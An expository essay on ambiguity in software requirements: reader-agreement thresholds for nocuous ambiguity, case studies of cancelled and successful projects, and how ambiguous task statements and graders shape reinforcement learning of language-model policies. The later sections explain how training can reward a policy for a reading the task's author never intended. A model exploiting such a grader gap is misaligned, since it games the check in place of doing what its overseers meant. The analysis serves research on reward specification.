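| "For up to 12 aircraft, the program shall use the small display format." | No. The twelfth aircraft may or may not count. | Yes. Run the program with 12 aircraft. |
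| "The program shall usually warn the patient before the doctor." | No. The doctor may be receiving a warning or giving one. | No. "Usually" sets no threshold. |

The password rule is unambiguous only in Berry's practical sense. Another reader might still ask whether an accented letter counts as one character or two, since some systems store it as two.

Like the requirement about the infinite loop, vague requirements such as "the program shall work well" can't be verified by a test, even though they don't have two separate readings. Most of the wordings on the ISO list cause this problem.

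The aircraft requirement is the most misleading of the four, because its test gives a definite result. Suppose the customer wants the small format for 12 aircraft, but the programmer and the tester both think the limit excludes the twelfth. The tester runs the program with 12 aircraft and sees the large format, as expected, so the program passes verification but fails validation. Replacing "usually" with "in at least 95% of cases" would make the last requirement just as misleading, because it could then be tested but what the doctor is doing would still be unclear.

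Some recent measurements are consistent with treating verifiability and unambiguity as separate qualities. *QUARE* (2026) compares three systems in which several language-model agents work together to produce requirements. One of them, also called QUARE, scored much higher than the others for verifiability but not clearly higher for unambiguity. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model gave QUARE 4.96 for verifiability and the other two about 3.95. For unambiguity, it gave QUARE 4.24 and the others 4.19 and 4.41. Human raters who scored a sample put all three within 0.04 of one another on unambiguity.

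One example from Inthongsuk and colleagues is less convincing. Their tool, which uses a language model to assess requirements, rated "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments" as unambiguous but unverifiable, because the sentence gives no observable condition for acceptance. But the sentence is arguably ambiguous too. The user may need to delete an attachment and keep the message, or only to delete the two together. The tool counted six independent capabilities in its explanation, which assumes the first reading.

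### What a grader can and cannot settle

An automatic grader is a finite process that must be practical to run on every attempt, so a training task comes with the sort of check that IEEE asks for. But that check applies only to the condition the grader tests. Adding a grader doesn't reduce the number of ways to read the task statement.

Suppose the aircraft requirement is part of a task statement, and its author wants the small format for 12 aircraft. If the tests use only 5 and 20 aircraft, programs built on either reading pass, so the reward doesn't depend on which format the policy uses for 12. A test that uses 12 and requires the small format enforces the intended reading, but it also fails attempts based on the other reasonable reading. If the test writer read the sentence the other way, the test requires the large format, and training rewards that reading over the intended one.

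The task is verifiable in all three cases, but the author cannot tell the second case from the third by the scores alone. In both, some attempts pass and others fail because of the twelfth aircraft. Only comparing the task with what the author wanted can separate them. That is a question of correctness, and IEEE offers no procedure for it beyond checking against other documents or asking the customer or user. Davis's test can help beforehand if the ten readers have not seen the grader. If they disagree about 12 aircraft, the author knows to rewrite the sentence and check which reading the tests enforce. Their agreement is less informative, because the policy may read the statement differently.

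IEEE's advice to remove or revise any requirement that nobody can check also applies to task statements. In the archive task, "Keep the export simple" has no effect on the reward if no part of the grader measures simplicity. The task's author could delete the sentence, ask a second language model to judge the result, or replace the sentence with a limit such as "no more than five columns". The limit is easy to test, but if the author meant that a shop clerk should be able to understand the file, the policy can earn the full reward with five columns of unexplained codes.

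## When an ambiguity is harmful: agreement among readers

Davis's ten-reader test treats a single dissenting reader as a sign of ambiguity, and few specifications would pass it. In 2006, Francis Chantree, Bashar Nuseibeh, Anne de Roeck and Alistair Willis proposed looking instead at how much readers disagree. They treated ambiguity as depending on both the text and the group reading it, so the same sentence can be safe for one group and dangerous for another. An ambiguity needs rewriting only if it is nocuous (harmful), meaning that readers interpret it differently. If nearly all of them interpret it the same way, it is innocuous.

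### The threshold

"Nearly all" needs a number. Suppose N judges read a sentence and nᵢ of them choose reading i. That reading's share is pᵢ = nᵢ/N. For a chosen threshold t, the ambiguity is nocuous if

max pᵢ < t,

meaning that no reading wins at least a share t of the judges. Otherwise it is innocuous.

An invented requirement reads, "The server matches the invoices to the orders and archives them." If 12 of 17 judges think the server archives the invoices, 4 think it archives the orders, and 1 thinks it archives both, then the most common reading has 12/17 of the judges, or 71%. The ambiguity is therefore innocuous at a threshold of t = 60% and nocuous at t = 80%. Setting t to 100% gives Davis's test.

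The formula ignores how the remaining judges answered, which can matter a lot. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, 2007) describes a survey in which a real phrase, "security and privacy requirements", also had a top share of 12 out of 17. Twelve judges thought "requirements" went with both nouns, one thought it went only with "privacy", and four called the phrase ambiguous. On a project, those four would probably ask someone. In the invoice example, five judges hold a minority reading and none has noticed a problem. Chantree calls an ambiguity acknowledged when readers notice it and unacknowledged when they read it differently without noticing, and considers the unacknowledged kind more immediately dangerous.

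### Phrases with "and" and "or"

Chantree's thesis covers coordination ambiguity, where a modifier may apply to one or both of the words joined by "and" or "or". The data set held 138 phrases from requirements documents, each with exactly two possible structures. Seventeen academics and research students in computing judged each phrase. They could choose either structure or answer that the phrase was "ambiguous so that it might lead to misunderstanding".

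Chantree settled on 17 people by calculating how often careless answers would agree by chance. If 11 people guess at random between two readings, there is about a 3% chance that no more than two of them will reject a given reading. Chantree therefore took 11 as the minimum, then added half as many again because a pilot study suggested that about a third of the answers would be "ambiguous".

Surveying 17 people about every phrase in a specification would cost too much, so the next step was to predict their answers automatically. Chantree used seven heuristics. Three of them draw on word statistics from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of general English. Chantree, Willis and colleagues, in *Detecting Dangerous Coordination Ambiguities Using Word Distribution*, explain these three:

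- If writers often join the two words with "and" or "or", the modifier probably covers both. "Security" and "privacy" pass this test.
- If the two words appear in similar contexts, the modifier probably covers both. "Wine" and "beer" are similar in this sense because people drink both.
- If the modifier occurs with the nearer word but never with the farther one, it probably covers only the nearer. In "project manager and designer", the corpus has many project managers and no project designers.

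The other four compare features such as word endings and phrase length. Any of the seven heuristics can fail. For example, "process" and "store" are used in similar contexts, so the second heuristic predicts that in "processed and stored in database" both the processing and the storing happen in the database, but only one of the 17 judges read it that way.

Chantree combined the heuristics by labelling a phrase innocuous if any one of them gave that result, then tested the combination on phrases that had not been used for tuning. Of the phrases it labelled innocuous, 62.2% were innocuous (its precision), and it found 56.3% of all the innocuous phrases (its recall). Labelling every phrase innocuous would have given a precision of 54.3%.

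These figures are weak for a safety check. They imply that the classifier would clear about 68 of the 138 phrases as harmless, but that about 26 of those would be nocuous. The figures also depend on a more complicated rule than the threshold. That rule counted a phrase as nocuous if "ambiguous" was at least as common an answer as either reading, or if the minority reading's share of the other answers was above the average for the whole set. Adding phrases to the set could therefore change the verdict on one already in it.

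Chantree also tested the plain threshold, combining the heuristics with logistic regression. Near t = 57%, where about half the phrases were nocuous, accuracy was 14 percentage points better than giving the same answer every time. Between 60% and 75%, the range that suits more critical systems, the average gain was only 2.7 points. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, later reached an average accuracy above 75% on the same phrases with two new heuristics and a different learning algorithm. But at very high and very low thresholds, their method still did no better than giving the same answer every time.

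### Pronouns

The same group then studied referential ambiguity, in which a pronoun could refer to more than one thing. For *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) collected 200 cases from 11 requirements documents and obtained at least 13 judgments on each from a pool of 38 computing professionals. In "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven judges thought "it" referred to the schema and six to the system behavior. In "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", all 13 chose the prototype.

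Counting the answers was harder than for coordination, because two different answers can mean the same thing. One requirement mentions "the CCSDS parameters" and then "these parameters", and says what happens "if they are valid". Seven judges said "they" referred to the first phrase and seven said the second, but both phrases refer to the same parameters. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a program to merge such answers before applying the threshold.

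Their classifier uses 17 heuristics, such as whether a noun agrees with the pronoun in number and how close the two are. It uses these to predict whether each candidate noun would be the judges' preferred choice, the choice of only some judges, or the choice of none. It then combines the predictions to decide whether the ambiguity is nocuous. The table shows how well it found nocuous cases.

| Threshold t | Cases that are nocuous | Precision | Recall |
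|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 95% |
| 60% | 21.5% | 31% | 98% |
| 70% | 33% | 44% | 98% |
| 80% | 48% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 67% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

A program that flagged every pronoun would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the value in the second column. The classifier's precision is 2 to 14 points higher. At t = 80%, the classifier misses about two of the roughly 95 nocuous cases but flags more than 160 of the 200 pronouns, so an analyst who trusted it would save less than a fifth of the work. Yang and colleagues chose this balance, following advice from Berry and colleagues that a tool should find every instance even if it raises false alarms.

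*Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023) describes how other researchers rebuilt and released this detector. Their annotators marked each requirement as ambiguous or unambiguous, and for the unambiguous ones they named the noun that the pronoun referred to. Naming the noun can expose unacknowledged ambiguity, where two people both call a sentence clear but name different nouns. *TAPHSIR* (2022) presents a later tool that found all the ambiguous requirements in its evaluation, including the unacknowledged cases. That result alone is weak evidence, because a tool that flagged every requirement would also find all the ambiguous ones.

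### Choosing the judges and the threshold

In the pronoun study, raising the threshold from 50% to 100% increases the share of nocuous cases from 10% to 80%. The judgments give no reason to prefer any threshold in that range. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user, and suggest tolerating less ambiguity in a safety-critical system than in a cookbook. They also advise analysts to deal with the worst cases first by starting at a high threshold and lowering it. Their own definition implies the opposite order, because a low threshold picks out only the cases with the most disagreement, and raising it adds milder ones.

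A threshold that is safe when one person implements a requirement may be too low when several people must write parts that fit together. If 80% of readers share a reading, the ambiguity is innocuous at t = 80%. But if five programmers read the sentence independently, the chance that they all take the majority reading is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Small panels also make the top share imprecise. When 12 of 17 judges agree, the 95% confidence interval for the share among similar readers runs from about 47% to 87%, which includes both thresholds in the invoice example, 60% and 80%. Seventeen judges are enough to distinguish an even split from near-unanimity, but not to determine reliably whether a sentence's top share is above or below either threshold.

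The choice of judges can matter more than their number. Yang and colleagues point out that an ambiguity may be harmless to customers and programmers who know the field but harmful to a translator who uses the same text to prepare a foreign-language manual. They also showed their judges each passage without the surrounding text. In one case, 7 of 13 judges could not decide what "it" referred to, although the original section heading might have made it clear. The missing context probably made some sentences seem more harmful than they were.

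The form of the question can also make judges seem more alert to ambiguity. Chantree's survey marked both structures with brackets, and about 81% of those who did not choose the majority reading answered "ambiguous" instead of choosing the other one. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, annotators who saw only the ambiguous sentences disagreed widely about what followed from them. When the researchers showed them the possible readings, 93.7% on average accepted all the valid ones. People recognize a second reading far more readily when someone points it out, but a specification does not list its possible readings.

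### Agreement is not correctness

The formula does not take into account what the author meant. In "processed and stored in database", 11 of the 17 judges thought that only the storing happened in the database, so the phrase is innocuous at t = 60%. If the author wanted the processing done there too, the phrase would still count as innocuous, because most of the judges shared the same wrong reading. The pump rule in the handbook by Berry and colleagues is a more serious case, since the project's software engineers all assumed the same dangerous reading.

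Yang and colleagues' tool flags sentences for the author, who knows what they should mean and can rewrite them. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the tool finds the correct reading. When all the readers make the same mistake about a sentence, the tool does not flag it, and the author has no reason to look at it again.

One remedy is for the author to write down the intended reading before the survey and then count the share of judges who chose it. A low share indicates a problem whether or not the other judges agree with one another. This works only for questions someone has thought to ask, so it would have helped with the database phrase but not with the pumps, where nobody had noticed the alternative readings.

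Disagreement can also be harmless. Yang and colleagues apply the label "nocuous" (harmful) to a sentence in which a program dumps table data into a text file and sends the file to a remote site, "where it is loaded into the destination database". About half the judges thought "it" meant the data, and about half thought it meant the file. Since the file contains the data, programmers would probably write the same code under either reading. An ambiguity is harmful when its readings lead to different systems, and a vote on the meaning of a pronoun measures that only indirectly.

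### Samples from one model as judges

A company that screens thousands of task statements could replace the 17 people with 17 samples from a language model. The arithmetic stays the same, but the top share now estimates how often one model gives its most common reading at one sampling setting. With the randomness set to zero, the samples are nearly identical, so almost every sentence is classified as innocuous. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they all come from the same reader.

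*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system of this kind. A model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations matched. The system flagged 12 requirements. One problem was a pair of air-detection limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which left unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. After a round of rewriting guided by the solver, agreement reached 100%. This shows that the new text is clear to the model, but not that it is correct, because a rewrite that put 200 in the wrong range would have produced the same agreement.

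Agreement between samples is poor evidence of correctness even when a question has a known answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 samples per question on graduate-level multiple-choice problems. When at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than those from a smaller version, but were no more accurate. Current models would make fewer mistakes on such questions than GPT-4.1, which is old, but a model can still become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options, so anyone who asks a model to choose between readings should shuffle the readings.

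Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so the study comes close to testing whether agreement among models predicts how people read. The number of effectively independent votes among k judges is

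k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority in 9.1% of cases. Human annotators were not fully independent either, but Kohli's figures for them are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

The formula's value cannot exceed 1/φ, however large k becomes. Kohli did not apply it to repeated samples from a single model, but errors in such samples should be more strongly correlated than errors from different models. If φ were 0.9, a thousand samples would count as about 1.1 votes. Shared training is a likely reason that different models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more correlated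 errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Samples are better suited to showing which readings a particular policy will try when it is given the task statement. In the customer-list task, 48 of 64 attempts required matching names as well as matching email addresses, a top share of 75%. At t = 70%, the word "duplicate" is therefore innocuous for this policy, although the grader rewards the other reading. After enough training, nearly every attempt may match by email alone, and the word would then be innocuous at almost any threshold, even though the sentence is the same and people still disagree about it. Anyone who uses samples to look for ambiguity should therefore take them before the policy has trained on the task, and compare the most common reading with what the author meant and with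 what the grader rewards.

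## How readers miss ambiguity, and how much damage follows

Surveys such as Chantree's ask people to look closely at one phrase. On a project, people read hundreds of requirements to find out what to build, and they seldom ask whether a sentence has a second meaning, so they miss many ambiguities. For a long time, requirements engineers relied on assumptions about whether this does much damage.

### Choosing a meaning without noticing

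Berry compares "Students enroll in six courses per term" with "Students enroll in hundreds of courses per term". The grammar is the same, but readers take the first sentence to be about each student and the second to be about all the students together, because they know roughly how many courses one student can take. Hardly anyone notices making a choice. This unconscious disambiguation works well here, but it fails when the reader's knowledge leads to a different meaning from the writer's, because the reader then has no reason to ask what the writer meant.

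Berry and colleagues cite Donald Gause's list of the five most important sources of requirements failure: "too much unrecognized disambiguation", poor handling of conflict, an unclear statement of the problem, confusion about who is responsible for what, and lack of awareness of the risks. Gause reasons that people settle on one meaning without noticing and then build on it. Some of the resulting design decisions are also unconscious, while others are deliberate but rest on an unexamined assumption.

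Writers have the same blind spot, which Berry calls subconscious ambiguation. A writer who knows what she means does not see that her sentence could mean something else. If the reader misses the ambiguity too, neither asks about it, although they may still understand each other. The handbook's example is "I only saw one movie today". Strictly, "only" modifies "saw", so the sentence means that the speaker saw the movie without hearing it. Two people communicate well if both know this rule or neither does, but misunderstandings are more likely when only one of them knows it.

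Translating the text into a formal notation does not solve the problem. Kamsties and colleagues point out that an engineer who misreads an ambiguous sentence will produce a formal requirement that is unambiguous and wrong, and that the customer's experts often cannot read the notation well enough to object. In their experiments at two German universities, students who used a specification language to build a model from a requirements document detected only 9% of its ambiguities, though they interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly.

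Most missed ambiguities were therefore harmless, but a 28% failure rate is still high. At that rate, readers would misread about 16 of the ambiguities in a document with 58, like the one from Kamsties's dissertation. A project team might do better than the students, because it has months to discover its mistakes.

### The water pumps

A whole team of engineers read the handbook's pump rule the same way without noticing that they had made a choice. The rule, from Parnas, Asmis and Madey's 1991 article *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, requires the pumps to shut off if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The engineers took the water level to mean the minimum level over that time.

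Suppose that the average level is 101.5 meters, and that smooth waves carry the surface two meters above and below it every two seconds. The four readings then give these results:

| Measure of the past four seconds | Value | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.5 m | Shut off |
| Median | 101.5 m | Shut off |
| Root mean square | About 101.51 m | Shut off |
| Minimum | 99.5 m | Keep running |

More generally, if the average level is m and the waves rise and fall by a, the minimum is m − a. Under the engineers' reading, the pumps stop only when

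m − a > 100.

With two-meter waves, the average can climb to 102 meters and the crests to 104 before the pumps shut off. Rougher water delays the shutoff further, when a safety rule should make it happen sooner. Berry and colleagues conclude that the right measure for the tank is the root mean square. Only the engineers' reading is dangerous in this example, since the mean or the median would work almost as well as the root mean square.

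The handbook says its writers made the same assumption, even though they were writing about ambiguity, because the text leading up to the requirement did not mention waves. If the surface is flat, the four readings are practically equivalent, and the minimum is the easiest to program. It is also arguably the most literal reading of "remains above". Studying the sentence more carefully would therefore not have helped the engineers much, because they lacked a fact about the tank.

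According to Kamsties and colleagues, Parnas and his coauthors consider ambiguities of this kind very common in informal requirements. But the example describes only a potential accident, and one striking case cannot show how often such misreadings cause harm.

### The case for searching early

The usual argument for removing ambiguities early is that errors cost more to fix later. Berry and colleagues say that an error that costs X to fix during requirements specification costs about 10X during coding and about 200X after deployment. They conclude that a project could reasonably spend as much as 90% of its budget on requirements.

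This argument leaves out the chance that an ambiguity becomes an error at all. If finding and removing an ambiguity early costs c, repairing the resulting error later costs L, and the chance of such an error is p, then the early work pays when

pL > c.

If c is X and L is 200X, a special search is worthwhile when p is above 0.5%. If the programmers would catch the error during coding, L is 10X and p must be above 10%. Searching also takes time even when it finds nothing, which raises c. Whether a special search is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on p, and until 2010 there was little evidence about p.

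### A cancelled project

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a project in which a contractor in the Netherlands built a data-processing system that combined maps with a rule engine. The work took about 21 person-years, or more than 40,000 hours, against an estimate of 10,000 hours. An independent test team then found over 100 blocking issues, and the project ended in May 2009. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of these issues.

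The specification was unclear. De Bruijn and Dekkers sampled 102 of its 279 requirements and gave them to two requirements engineers and a software engineer, none of whom knew the project. For two and a half days, each wrote down the most fitting interpretation of every requirement. They then met to compare interpretations, and had to support any claimed difference with an argument or an example. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three interpretations of 25, so 66 of the 102 requirements (65%) were ambiguous.

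Two other tests gave higher figures. Reviewers who used the handbook's classification found ambiguity in about 80% of the sample, most often vagueness. A program that parses Dutch found more than one grammatical structure in 94 of the 95 requirements it could parse, but many of those structures had the same meaning. The panel's figure is the most relevant because it counts differences between actual readers. It may be slightly too high, because in at least one case the panel members believed they disagreed but would probably have built the same thing.

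De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for damage. The testers had reported 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned the requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers read them all, picked out five that looked likely to involve ambiguity, and added 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity for an issue only if four conditions held:

1. The implementation satisfied the requirement.
2. The test team rejected it because of a different but also valid interpretation.
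3. The test team respected the contractor's freedom to choose a design.
4. Removing the ambiguity from the requirement would have prevented the difference.

One complaint, for example, was that users could not control the application from the keyboard. The requirement asked for keyboard and mouse control, and the developers had provided both. The testers had expected other key combinations and did not know about the existing ones. But the requirement deliberately left the choice of keys open, and the testers and developers understood it the same way. De Bruijn and Dekkers therefore classified the issue as a feature the testers had not found.

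Only one of the 40 issues met all four conditions. The testers complained that a batch file took too long to process, and the requirement asked for processing "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor never learned what would count as reasonable. One engineer spent about three months, or 550 hours, making the program faster. Under the narrower definition, this requirement was vague rather than ambiguous, so none of the 40 issues came from ambiguity.

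The 550 hours were about 2% of the overrun. The contractor also spent 180 budgeted hours on workshops to clarify the requirements with the customer. These are the hours that de Bruijn and Dekkers could identify, and the project's records do not show how much of the remaining overrun came from unclear text.

The contractor accepted 27 of the other issues as faults in the implementation. De Bruijn and Dekkers looked more closely at 13 of these and found no matching requirement for nine. They had already found no matching requirement for five other issues, so at least 14 of the 40 issues concerned something the specification did not mention. In this project, missing information seems to have caused more trouble than sentences with two meanings.

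The four conditions can detect an ambiguity only if the testers and developers read the requirement differently. If both had misread it in the same way, as with the pumps, the testers would have reported nothing. The list of issues also leaves out mistakes that the developers corrected before the acceptance tests.

The random sample could also have missed a few cases. If three of the 104 issues outside the suspicious five came from ambiguity, the chance that 35 random picks included none of them is

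(69 × 68 × 67) / (104 × 103 × 102) ≈ 29%.

De Bruijn and Dekkers reduced this risk by reading all 109 descriptions first. Their study is therefore good evidence that open disagreement over what the requirements meant did not cause this project to fail, but it is weaker evidence about misreadings that nobody noticed.

They also tried removing ambiguity in advance. They rewrote five requirements using the handbook's rules in about half a day, and the panel then agreed on four of them. The fifth still contained a vague word, which they could have removed only by prescribing a design the customer had not asked for. At the same speed, rewriting the roughly 180 ambiguous requirements in the document would take about 18 working days. That is close to the 180 hours of workshops, but it does not include checking with the customer that the new sentences are correct.

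### Successful projects

*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) describes a successful project that Philippo and colleagues studied in 2013. The project had 205 requirements, and its developers tested it continually. Three of 100 randomly sampled defects came from ambiguous requirements, and Philippo estimated that they would cost very little to repair. If the sample was representative, ambiguous requirements probably caused between about 1% and 9% of the project's defects.

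Ribeiro suspected that both studies had missed the expensive ambiguities, which may be too rare to appear in a random sample. She therefore looked for persistent ambiguities, which survive repeated reviews because people do not recognize the wording as ambiguous and so never discuss it.

Ribeiro searched for five kinds of ambiguity, involving misplaced words such as "only", pronouns and similar references, omitted words, plurals, and the phrases "if so" and "if not". Her example of the last is a text message from a television show: "If you're coming to the party, bring cupcakes. If not, no problem." The recipient cannot tell whether it is fine to stay away or fine to come without cupcakes. These constructions are hard to avoid even for an expert, and Ribeiro admits that she used several while writing her thesis about them.

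One company gave her the specifications of three systems it had built for its own use, with 12,054 requirements on 277 pages. She knew nothing about the projects, which made it easier to read the sentences as written, without the team's knowledge of what they meant. She examined about 3,000 places where a word or phrase might signal a persistent ambiguity. In nearly all of them, the context left only one sensible meaning. She also dropped cases where comments showed that the team had discussed the problem, or where knowledge of the business would probably have resolved it. That left 18 ambiguities: 11 in references, six in plurals and one in the position of "only".

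Ribeiro ranked the ambiguities by the damage they could do and took the worst to each project's chief requirements engineer, but the engineers had time for only four. One affected which data structures the program needed, one affected the maximum size of a data structure, and two affected how a process worked. One of the last two had five possible interpretations. None of the chief engineers had been aware of the ambiguities, but each reported that the whole team had understood the requirement in the same way. None of the four had caused any known problem, though the software had been in use for several years.

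Ribeiro and Berry (2020) present *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* as an attempt to falsify the two earlier results. The attempt failed, which supports those results, especially since Berry had argued for years that ambiguity was dangerous. Ribeiro and Berry conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved resolve ambiguities in the same way, consciously or not.

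That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, which covers four ambiguities at one company and relies on what each chief engineer remembered about the team's understanding. Ribeiro did not ask the team members separately, so she could not have found out whether two of them had unknowingly read a sentence differently. The years of use without trouble are better evidence, but they show only that the final behavior was acceptable. In one case, agreement may not have been necessary, because other applications controlled the relevant process and the ambiguity never came up there.

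The search also left out three important types of ambiguity (lexical, attachment and coordination) because Ribeiro believed people know about them and would settle them in discussion. But Chantree's judges sometimes interpreted coordination differently without noticing that a phrase was ambiguous. Ribeiro's method would also have missed the danger in the pump requirement. It would have flagged the plural "pumps", which could shut off separately or together, but not "remains above". We can therefore learn little from the results about ambiguities that only an expert can see.

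Ribeiro acknowledges that not searching for persistent ambiguities would have been the cheapest approach for these three projects. She still thinks a search could be worthwhile, particularly for systems such as nuclear power plants, where one mistake could kill people.

### Rare failures

The three studies cover five projects, three of them from one company. They make it unlikely that ambiguous wording is a leading cause of defects in projects like these, but they cannot rule out rare disasters. If one project in ten suffered a ruinous misreading, five independent projects would still have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of all avoiding one.

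If a few ambiguities cause disasters, the average loss can be high even when the typical loss is close to zero. Suppose that one ambiguity in 1,000 leads to a loss of 10,000 hours and the others cause no loss. The average is then ten hours per ambiguity, but someone who examines 100 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss at all. No one knows whether real projects follow this pattern. The pump example shows only that it is possible, which is a reason to search more thoroughly where a mistake could kill someone than where a programmer could correct it in an afternoon.

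The projects were also unusual in ways that probably reduced the damage. The contractor on the cancelled project knew from the start that the specification was unclear. De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest, but did not test, that a document with a poor reputation makes people ask more questions, while one that looks good may give them false confidence. Ribeiro's three specifications were high quality and still caused no known damage, but that company had other protections.

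### What absorbed the ambiguity

Shared background was one protection for the teams in Ribeiro's study. Their company wrote software for its own business, and the members of each team knew how that business worked. This helps to explain why they agreed on the meaning of sentences whose ambiguity they had never discussed. But Ribeiro warns that a new team member, an outside supplier or someone with a different native language might settle on another reading, also unconsciously.

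Talking with the customer may also have helped the developers understand the requirements. On the cancelled project, they held workshops with the customer and produced an elaborate design, though the customer never formally approved it. The review panel had similar knowledge of the field but no contact with the customer, and its members disagreed on 65% of the requirements. This suggests that general expertise was not enough to settle what the requirements meant. But the test team, which had little contact with the developers and based its findings on the original document, rarely disagreed with them about the meaning. De Bruijn and Dekkers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

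Repeated review also helped. Ribeiro's company finished the requirements before it started building, and its engineers inspected the documents several times. Comments in the text show that they noticed some ambiguities and asked for details, but the 18 that Ribeiro found survived these inspections. Review probably resolved the ambiguities that people could recognize, and the familiarity that a team gains from months of discussion probably resolved many of the rest.

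None of the studies compared similar projects with and without these protections, so we cannot tell from them how much each protection contributed. Of the readers studied, the panel of three professionals came closest to having only the text, and they gave three different interpretations of a quarter of the requirements.

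## Cooperative readers and trained policies

Shared background, workshops and reviews protect a project from ambiguity only if the readers of its requirements are trying to work out what the customer meant. Most programmers are, because the customer has to accept the result. When reinforcement learning begins, a language model is also good at working out what people mean. But training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even if it depends on a reading of the task that the task's author didn't intend.

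### How a developer recovers what a text leaves unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the classic account of how people understand more than they are told. Grice compares conversation to two people mending a car. If one of them needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, not two or six. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what the shared purpose requires at that stage. His more specific maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity.

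A hearer who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims can infer things the speaker did not say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. To work out such an implicature, the hearer starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and asks what else the speaker must believe for the remark to be helpful. The hearer also relies on background knowledge that both people know they share.

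Developers reason in the same way. Suppose a client writes, "Add a button that exports the customer list." She does not name a file format or say that the customers should still be in the database afterwards. The developer assumes that she wants to use the list somewhere, so he picks a format that her office software can open. He also keeps the records in the database, because he assumes she would have mentioned it if she wanted something as unusual as deleting them.

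This reasoning has limits. Grice points out that a speaker can cancel an implicature or openly refuse to cooperate, for example by saying that her lips are sealed. When several assumptions would each make a remark sensible, the implicature is indeterminate. If the customer's software opens two formats, the developer cannot infer from her silence which one she prefers. Later theories modify or replace Grice's maxims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the developer only needs to assume that the customer chose her words to be understood.

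### Two readers of one instruction

A cooperative reader and a policy can respond differently to a small programming task such as "Remove duplicates from [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]." The task could mean keeping one copy of each value, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or removing every value that has a duplicate, which gives [1, 3, 5].

Linguists have a mathematical model of the cooperative reader, which *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) builds up in three layers. An imaginary literal listener takes words at face value. A speaker prefers words that would inform that listener well. The real listener then reasons backward from the words to what the speaker probably meant. With the context written in, the last step is

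P(m | u, c) ∝ P(m | c) × P(u | m, c),

where m is a reading, u is the words and c is the context. The first factor on the right is how likely the reading was before anyone spoke. The second is how likely someone with that meaning would be to choose these words. A cooperative reader picks the reading with the highest result.

Suppose that 80% of the people who might give such an instruction want one copy of each value, and that they say "remove duplicates" 60% of the time. The other 20% want [1, 3, 5], but use those words only 20% of the time, because "keep the values that occur once" is clearer. The probability that the author wants one copy of each is then

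(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 92%.

Context can reverse the answer. If the numbers come from tickets scanned at a concert, and the organizer distrusts any number that appears twice, perhaps only 10% of authors would want to keep one copy. The same calculation then gives a 25% chance that the author wants to keep one copy, so a cooperative reader returns [1, 3, 5].

Training a policy maximizes a different quantity, the average score

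J(π) = E[R(a)],

where π is the policy, a is an attempt that the policy makes after reading the task statement, and R(a) is the grader's score for it. The author's intended reading m does not appear in this formula. It affects training only if the author built it into the grader. The words still matter, because they influence which attempts the policy makes in the first place.

Suppose that 3 of 10 attempts return [1, 3, 5] and the grader accepts only that list. The average reward is 0.3. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.458. In general, if a fraction p of the attempts pass, the advantages are

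√((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail,

as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) derives. Here they are about +1.53 for the three passing attempts and −0.65 for the other seven. The update makes [1, 3, 5] more likely, whichever list the author wanted. If the grader accepted only [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the same ten attempts would have the same advantages with the signs reversed.

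If no attempt returns the list that the grader accepts, the policy learns nothing from this task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group.

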